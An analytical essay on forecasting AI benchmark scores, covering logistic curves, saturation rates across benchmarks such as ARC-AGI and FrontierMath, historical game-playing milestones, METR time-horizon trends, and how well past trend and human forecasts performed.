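In the equation, a single capability score determines how well a model does on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and their results include clear exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on coding and Google more on tasks that involve images.

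Even within mathematics, models with the same capability score can get quite different results. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended reasoning) and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an ECI of about 138.6, but Claude scored 40% on OTIS Mock AIME and Gemini scored 73%. At the rate in the table above, that gap corresponds to about five months of progress.

Other researchers have found that using more than one number to describe a model's ability predicts its scores better than using a single number. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for filling in missing benchmark results, which predicted withheld scores best when it used two dimensions of ability. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found two main components in benchmark scores, the larger of which corresponds roughly to general capability. He named the other "Claudiness" because it combines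 strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single number did. Part of the advantage probably comes from including human results, since most people find abstract puzzles easy and advanced science questions hard, and many models show the opposite pattern. The data also covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

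These results mean that a forecast should set r to the growth rate of the abilities the task requires. If developers put most of their effort into coding, a forecast that uses the growth rate from coding benchmarks will underestimate how long the climb takes on an image task. This problem affects the frontier score less than the scores of individual models, because the frontier score always comes from whichever developer is strongest at the task.

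### When the rate of progress changes

The formula also assumes that capability grows at a constant rate during the climb. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a climb from 10% to 60% would take about 18 months at the earlier rate and 9 months at the later one. But their method for detecting accelerations also reported one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

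A later analysis supports the finding, at least for some kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o3 and one for all other models, fit best on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

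The fourth measure, based on a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on the conditions of that test, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which made a change in the trend harder to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results. A forecaster might therefore use a lower rate for tasks whose answers are harder to check.

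Growth could also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats overall capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve over time. It forecasts that capabilities will level off soon unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If capabilities leveled off when a benchmark score was halfway through its climb, the score would stall well below the benchmark's ceiling.

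The paper's evidence for a plateau is limited. Its S-curve matched past results much more closely than its exponential alternative, but because few models were available, the paper compared the curves on the same data it used to fit them. A close match to past data is little evidence of when growth will end. As of late August 2026, the *Four-Axis* analysis still found no sign of a slowdown at the frontier.

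*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between ECI scores depend on the assumptions behind the index, much as they do with IQ, which makes it hard to tell whether growth is steady at all. A different equation could stretch one part of the scale and shrink another, making growth appear to speed up or slow down on the same test results. The straight trend is still useful for forecasting scores on a new benchmark, as long as they respond to capability in the same way as scores on earlier benchmarks did.

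### When the highest possible score is below 100%

Some benchmarks contain faulty questions or wrong answer keys, so even a perfect system could not score 100%. Others have a chance level well above zero. If g is the chance level and c is the highest achievable score, the equation becomes

score = g + (c − g)σ(α(C − D)).

A forecaster converts each raw score s to (s − g)/(c − g) before using the climbing-time formula. This conversion extends the earlier correction for guessing. Epoch AI made the same adjustment in its analysis of WeirdML.

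Suppose errors in a benchmark limit the highest score to 90%, and guessing earns nothing. A raw score of 80% is then 89% of the achievable maximum. A climb from 5% to 80% takes about 13% longer than the uncorrected formula predicts, and one from 10% to 60% only about 7% longer. The score would approach 90% but never reach it, so a forecast that it would reach 90% would fail however capable the models became.

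## How fast scores rose after the first successes

Solving the climbing-time formula for the rate gives the average speed at which a benchmark's log-odds rose between two dated scores. A climb meets Weil's rule if that rate is at least 2.6 log-odds units a year, which is enough to raise a score from 10% to 60% within 12 months.

The table shows the results of this test for eleven sets of scores. Five pass and six fail. Scores rose more than twenty times as fast in the fastest set as in the slowest.

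| Scores | First | Last | Log-odds units a year | 10% to 60% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | below 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | more than 10 | 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's language models only | 5%, May 2024 | 75.7%, December 2024 | 7.0 | 4 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 5.7 | 5 months |
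| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), yearly competition | 24.0%, November 2025 | 91.3%, December 2026 | 3.2 | 10 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 16.1%, July 2026 | 2.7 | 12 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | 2.2 | 14 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), corrected for guessing | 18%, November 2023 | 84%, July 2025 | 1.9 | 17 months |
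| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 6.9%, March 2021 | 99.2%, April 2025 | 1.8 | 17 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | 1.8 | 17 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, all systems | 20%, 2020 | 97.5%, July 2026 | 0.8 | about 3 years |
| ImageNet (image recognition) | 71.8%, 2010 | 95.5%, 2015 | 0.4 | about 6 years |

Each rate is an average between two dates, so it doesn't show pauses or jumps. When the final score is near 100%, the rate also depends on very few questions. On MATH-500, going from 98.2% to 99.2% takes five more correct answers, but it adds as many log-odds units (0.8) as going from 50% to 69%.

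### Climbs fast enough for Weil's rule

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the log-odds of success had risen at a constant rate, the score would have passed 60% after about seven months and 80% after about nine, within the six to twelve months that Weil gave.

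Both scores come from small sets of problems (50 at launch and 43 after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark), so luck could have affected them. But even if the true success rate rose only from 16% (the top of the 95% interval for 3 successes in 50) to 88% (the bottom of the interval for 42 in 43), the log-odds would have risen by about 3.1 units a year, which is enough to satisfy the rule.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of games without instructions, so a system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% when it was released in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by early September. This climb took about half a year, less time than Weil allows for most climbs that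 start at 5 or 10%.

An ARC-AGI-3 score differs from the share of games a system wins. Each level has a maximum score, later levels count for more, and a system gets no bonus for outpacing the human players.

The test set-up also affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its past reasoning and condense long histories. But tripling a score of 1% adds only about 1.1 log-odds units, and the climb to 62.7% was at least 5.1. If a better set-up explained 1.1 of those units, the remaining 4 in half a year would still be close to the fast end of Weil's rule.

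*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a set-up of this kind. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. Entrants in its yearly competition have limited computing power and no internet access. Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Because the 2025 score was already well above 10%, these results test only the later part of the rise Weil described.

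The Remote Labor Index passes by the narrowest margin. Its score is still far from 60%, and will get there around April 2027 if its log-odds keep rising at 2.7 units a year. The result depends heavily on the starting score, which came from only 6 successes in 240 projects. If the true success rate at launch was 5%, the top of its 95% interval, the log-odds have risen by only about 1.7 units a year.

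### Slower climbs

Progress was slower on OpenAI's own research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete these tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At those rates, going from 10% to 60% would take 17 months on the shorter tasks and 14 months on the longer ones.

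The average score may have risen slowly partly because the tasks varied in difficulty. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. When difficulty varies this much, the average rises slowly even if success on each type of task climbs quickly.

The figures are also OpenAI's estimates from its own work, and the set of tasks was not fixed like a benchmark's. The estimates would understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

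Scores on two older benchmarks rose at similar rates. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score in each benchmark's original paper with recent results. On MATH-500, the best score rose from 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 99.2% for OpenAI's o3, released four years after the benchmark was published. Even if the average yearly gain did not satisfy Weil's rule, the gain in a single year could have.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4 scored 38.8% in November 2023. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 87.7%. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 18% and 84%. If GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed blindly, more than half of its correct answers were guesses. The correction raises the estimated rate of improvement from 1.5 to 1.9 units a year.

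Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, appeared in January 2025. Using data collected roughly a year later, Akhtar and colleagues report an 11.4-point gap between the best and fifth-best models. The standard error of that gap implies that the best model scored about 38%. Even if the best score was already 10% at release, it had risen by only about 1.7 log-odds units, well short of the 2.6 needed to reach 60%.

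### ARC-AGI-1's flat years

The two rates for ARC-AGI-1 in the table differ by a factor of almost nine, because other AI systems had already scored 20% long before the scores of OpenAI's language models began to rise. The frontier score was still around 34% in early 2024, so its log-odds had risen by only about 0.2 units a year since 2020. During the rest of 2024, they rose by 1.8 units, more than twice as much as in the previous four years.

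A forecaster who extended the trend in log-odds in early 2024 would have expected a score of 75.7% after about nine more years, but that score came within the year. Using log-odds corrects for the shape of the S-curve, but extending the trend cannot predict a change in how fast systems improve.

In slides about their study, Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a benchmark where scores stagnated until a breakthrough, in this case reasoning models. The ARC Prize competition also began in 2024, so greater effort may explain part of the acceleration.

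Scores have since approached those of people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who attempted the benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. The tasks were therefore solvable all along, and the low scores in the flat years reflected the limits of the AI systems.

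### How common saturation is

A table of well-known benchmarks can mislead, because people remember the ones where scores rose quickly. Akhtar and colleagues studied a broader sample. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major AI developers, added some from widely cited papers, and kept those that were text-only and had clear scoring rules and up-to-date results. They also added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as too few tests in languages other than English, and ended up with 60.

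Each benchmark's saturation index was calculated from its best and fifth-best scores, and a benchmark counted as saturated if its index was at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

The number 29 depends on how the index accounts for the number of questions in a test. On MATH-500, the five best scores lie between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index for these scores is 0.92 when calculated with the square root of the number of questions. With the full 500 questions, it would be about 0.14, which is low on the study's own scale.

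When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five, but the order of the benchmarks remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by how close they are to saturation than for counting how many have reached it.

Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because of how the index works. If the scores stay the same, quadrupling the number of questions squares the index, so an index of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the benchmark no longer counts as saturated. The extra questions make it possible to detect smaller differences between models, but they do not make the benchmark harder.

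Older benchmarks were only slightly more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a more consistent predictor in a regression that also included test size, question format and several other properties. But with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, a regression can fit the data closely and still predict new cases poorly.

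The figure for young benchmarks is the most useful for estimating how long scores take to climb, because any benchmark in that group that reached its ceiling did so within two years of release. If such a benchmark rose from 10% to 90%, its log-odds increased by at least 2.2 units a year. That minimum is slightly below the rate Weil's rule requires.

Some of those benchmarks may have stagnated instead. LiveBench, whose developers regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as probable stagnation. Scores on LiveBench could therefore climb again, whereas scores on MATH-500 have almost no room to rise.

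Faulty questions can also cause a plateau, as they have on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, so slower progress near that level would not show that AI has reached a limit.

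Hiding the test questions did not seem to delay saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' sample. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

### Chess, Go, StarCraft and image recognition

Before language models, AI systems often took decades to master a single task. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long these systems took to go from the bottom to the top of the range of human performance in several fields.

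| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

A fifth history, of English draughts, gives a time of more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts.

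The chess estimate uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a program that played at about 800 in 1957, roughly the level of a beginner. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest rating any person had achieved. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a 1997 match, but one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall.

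Chess programs improved slowly but steadily. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006. From 2006 to 2020, the best rating rose by another 656 points, to 3558, which is about 47 points a year. If a draw counts as half a win, a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1, or 2.3 log-odds units, so 43 points a year is about 0.25 log-odds units a year. At that pace, a program that scored 10% against a particular opponent would have needed more than ten years to score 60%. AI Impacts warns that the sources for the earliest ratings are poor.

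Progress in Go was much less steady. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs played better than human beginners. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. That corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which would have taken chess programs more than eight years at their average pace.

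Grace uses this gain to estimate when AlphaGo became superhuman. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over fully to human opponents, which may not be true of two closely related versions of AlphaGo.

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game. According to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), programs could probably beat a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998, a date based on private conversations with people who write such programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, by five games to none. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends partly on whether it may give commands faster than a person could.

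Most of those 20 years had passed before DeepMind began its project. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the project's announcement to November 2016, so AlphaStar reached professional level about two years later. A forecaster who used the full 20 years as the time needed to reach that level would overlook how quickly a well-funded team could make progress once it tried.

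Image recognition took the shortest time, about three years, to go from passing untrained people to passing trained ones. In the ImageNet contest, a program chooses five out of 1,000 categories for each picture and succeeds if one of them is correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares the programs' scores with those of five untrained people, who scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The better of two trained people scored 94.9%. The neural network AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the trained score in 2015 with 95.5%.

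Image recognition programs took much longer to reach the human range than to cross it. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from early image classifiers to AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2015, the log-odds rose by only about 0.45 units a year, so programs crossed the human range quickly mainly because it was narrow.

### Why the rates differ so much

Chess programs took about 16 times as long as image classifiers to cross their measured range, mostly because the range was wider. Chess programs had to gain about 12 log-odds units to get from beginner to superhuman, while image classifiers gained only about 1.3 between 2012 and 2015. The classifiers improved faster, but less than twice as fast. The comparison is rough because winning a game and naming an object are different kinds of success. The climbs in Weil's rule cover 2.6 to 4.3 units, also far less than the chess range.

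A new method can change how fast scores rise on a task. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved while most competitors relied on searching for short programs, then rose quickly once reasoning models arrived. AlphaGo brought a similar change to Go. Chess had no comparable change in its average rate of improvement between 1957 and 2020, so a forecaster could have extended its trend for decades with reasonable success.

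On ARC-AGI-1, extra computing power at the time of the test also raised scores, but much less than a change of model did. Moving from GPT-4o to the low-compute version of the o3 preview raised the score by 4.1 log-odds units. Giving the o3 preview 172 times as much computing power added only 0.8 units. However, the o3 preview had also needed more computation to train than GPT-4o.

Investment varies just as widely. The number of teams in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 1,455 in 2025 to 3,543 in 2026, when the winning score passed 90%. More teams have a better chance of finding an idea that works, but the 2026 entrants also had better open models to build on, so it is unclear from these figures how much each factor raised the score.

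These differences make any single base rate unreliable. In the first table, five of the seven sets of scores that begin in 2024 or later rose fast enough for Weil's rule, but none of the four that begin earlier did. A forecaster who used only the recent cases would put the chance of such a climb at about 70%, while one who used all eleven would put it at 45%. The cases are also not independent, since three of the five fast climbs come from the ARC-AGI series and two of the slower ones come from the same OpenAI study.

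A range of rates is more informative than a single typical rate. A benchmark that has just reached 5% would reach 60% in seven months at the rate of FrontierMath Tier 4 (5.7 units a year), in 22 months at the rate of MATH-500 (1.8 units a year), and in more than 13 years at the rate of computer chess. Judging by recent language-model benchmarks, the chess rate is unlikely to apply to a task that developers are actively working on, but it is more plausible for a task with a wide range of difficulty and little investment.

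## How well trend forecasts have done

The rates in the last section describe past progress, but a forecaster has to choose a rate in advance. Researchers can test a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they fit it to older data and check it against later data that they withheld, or they can publish a forecast and wait. Waiting is the stricter test, because researchers who run a backtest already know how things turned out and may favour a method that happens to suit the past.

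### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods of forecasting the frontier score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) and gets from there to a score in one of three ways.

The direct way is to fit an S-curve to the scores of frontier models:

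score = σ(ax + b),

where x is the release date or the training compute, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best.

The other two methods have two steps. A straight line first predicts a model's general ability, z = cx + d, and an S-curve then converts ability into a score, σ(ez + f). One method measures ability by PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other uses the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The straight line uses data only from frontier models, but the S-curve uses data from all models, because weaker models should show the same relationship between ability and score. This gives the S-curve more data than it has in the direct method.

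The backtest covered 38 language models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives extra weight to large misses. The table shows this error in percentage points, for frontier models only.

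| Measure of general ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasting from the release date, predicting PC-1 first cut the error by about a third. The release date predicts scores better than training compute does. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because the date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. There were few frontier models to test on, so small differences in the table may be noise.

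Forecasts of a model's scores would have a sizeable error even if forecasters knew its general ability exactly. When the researchers predicted scores from each model's actual PC-1, they were off by 6.8 points across all the models.

Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, so an error of 8.2 points can be most of the change being forecast. A benchmark that climbs at the slowest rate allowed by Weil's rule goes from 50% to 61% in that time. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

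### The forecasts for January 2026

The same paper, published in February 2025, forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks of practical work: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert). The researchers used release dates and Elo ratings because developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, and many models lack the benchmark results needed for PC-1.

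The first two benchmarks had separate forecasts for simple and strong set-ups. The simple set-up gave a model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. The forecasts for strong set-ups used the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with strong tooling was 87%, slightly too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9%, among the best at the time. The researchers had assumed a ceiling of 100%, but the actual ceiling may have been about 84% because of faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

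The forecast for models with simple tooling was 54%, which was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for models with only a command line. The set-ups differ, notably in how many steps a model may take, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

The forecasts for Cybench were 55% with simple tooling and 66% with strong tooling. Claude Opus 4.5 scored around 80% in Anthropic's tests. The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73. METR has since combined RE-Bench tasks with others to estimate time horizons, but a horizon for the whole collection does not show whether that forecast was right.

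Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era, when developers improved models mainly by increasing the amount of initial training.

### A trend that changed speed

A backtest by Ho and colleagues shows the effect of reasoning models more directly. They extended the trend in frontier capability scores from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's scores. They chose that date to make the test hard, because it fell just before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

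A small error in forecasting capability can become a large error in forecasting a benchmark score. A forecaster who kept using the growth rate from before April 2024 for the following year would have predicted a gain of 0.35 units instead of 0.69, which is 0.34 units too low. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model forecast to score 50% would then have scored 84%. On a very easy or very hard benchmark, the same mistake would have caused only a small error in the forecast score.

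The researchers found the April 2024 change by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the breakpoint that best fit the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. For the April 2024 change, the best-known break in the trend, the second line was about 1.95 times as steep, just below that threshold.

They also tried the method on simulated data. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But its false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. A forecaster who switched to a faster rate at every alarm would often do so when growth had not sped up. Waiting for more data reduces that risk, but on a benchmark that climbs from 10% to 60% in ten months, a delay of a few months can use up much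 of the warning time.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known trend in AI forecasting. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up since 2024, with one estimate putting the doubling time at about four months.

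The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates holds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would require six and a half more doublings, which would take nearly four years at the slower rate and just over two at the faster.

Later measurements favour the faster rate. The next table extends both from o3's release and compares them with METR's estimates for later models.

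| Model | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | 5 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9 hours | 33 hours | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes the figure to a report by The Information, which also gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast based on four-month doubling was only slightly too low after almost a year and a half, while the one based on seven-month doubling was too low by a factor of about four.

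The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks partway through. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set with more long tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but some changed noticeably. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three hours by April 2026, although the model was the same. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

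The confidence intervals are wide for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to find the limit of the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left METR with little evidence of where its limit was. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

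A month later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The result was good evidence that the seven-month trend was too slow but, given that warning, could not show whether the doubling time was four months or three.

The November update includes much longer tasks, so METR can measure longer time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that exponential growth continued on some abilities, while models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The main trend would be little help in predicting when models will produce useful ones, because it comes mostly from tasks that a computer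 can check.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that METR's data could equally show growth that was about to level off. It fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

An S-curve that starts at zero reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's estimates were 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so a curve that fits them closely and has its inflection point in June would be at about two hours then and level off at about four. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, METR's estimate after its March correction was 12 hours, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 5 hours.

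The paper also proposed a more complex model, in which a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until early July 2026, so for several months no measurement could have shown which was more accurate.

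They diverge after that. Once reasoning passes its inflection point, further gains from it can at most double the time horizon, and basic ability should have little left to add. On the seven-month trend, the horizon in July 2026 would have been about eight hours, so the ceiling would be around 16 hours or slightly more, well below a working week. The evidence against this version is still fairly new and depends on a single update with a new set of tasks.

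The two groups see such different curves in the same numbers partly because they measure error differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so predicting two minutes instead of one counts as much as predicting two hours instead of one. The single S-curve was fitted to the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons matter far more than all the early ones. Those longest horizons had grown by similar amounts from one model to the next, which looks like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

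METR objects that an S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate before growth has visibly slowed. The lower part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, the paper's two models used nearly the same data but implied plateaus a year apart.

But the paper's more general argument still holds, even though its predicted dates were wrong. It described its forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous prediction, and showed mathematically that a product of several S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. The exponential trend could therefore continue for years if new methods keep arriving, and there would be little warning in the trend if they stopped.

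### A possible second acceleration

Some evidence suggests growth sped up again in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased Anthropic models.

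If frontier capability as a whole grew at that rate, a gain that used to take 18 months would take nine to ten. There are good reasons to be cautious about using that rate in a forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats, including that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR's broader estimate is that growth sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

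A company's progress can also accelerate because it is catching up with its rivals. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this explains much of Anthropic's public progress. By September 2026, the frontier score across all developers had accelerated much less than Anthropic's. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made a similar point in May about Claude Mythos Preview. Its result on METR's chart had alarmed many people, but its score on Epoch AI's broader index was not far from the trend.

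### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI benchmark results, even though they can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a sudden increase in spending.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Forecasters predicted, among other things, the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. MATH is the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 was drawn. Steinhardt reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%.

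The best MATH score was about 7% when the contest began, so the forecasters were predicting progress on a task where systems had just begun to succeed. They expected the log-odds to rise by about 0.7 units, but the actual rise was 2.6. Much of it came from Google's Minerva, a system that had received extra training on scientific and mathematical text. On a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

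More recent panels have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and experienced forecasters about AI. The panel predicted that AI systems would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but they reached 33%. In 2026, the panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. By May, the best model had already reached 3.1 hours. At one doubling every four months, the remaining increase would take about two weeks.

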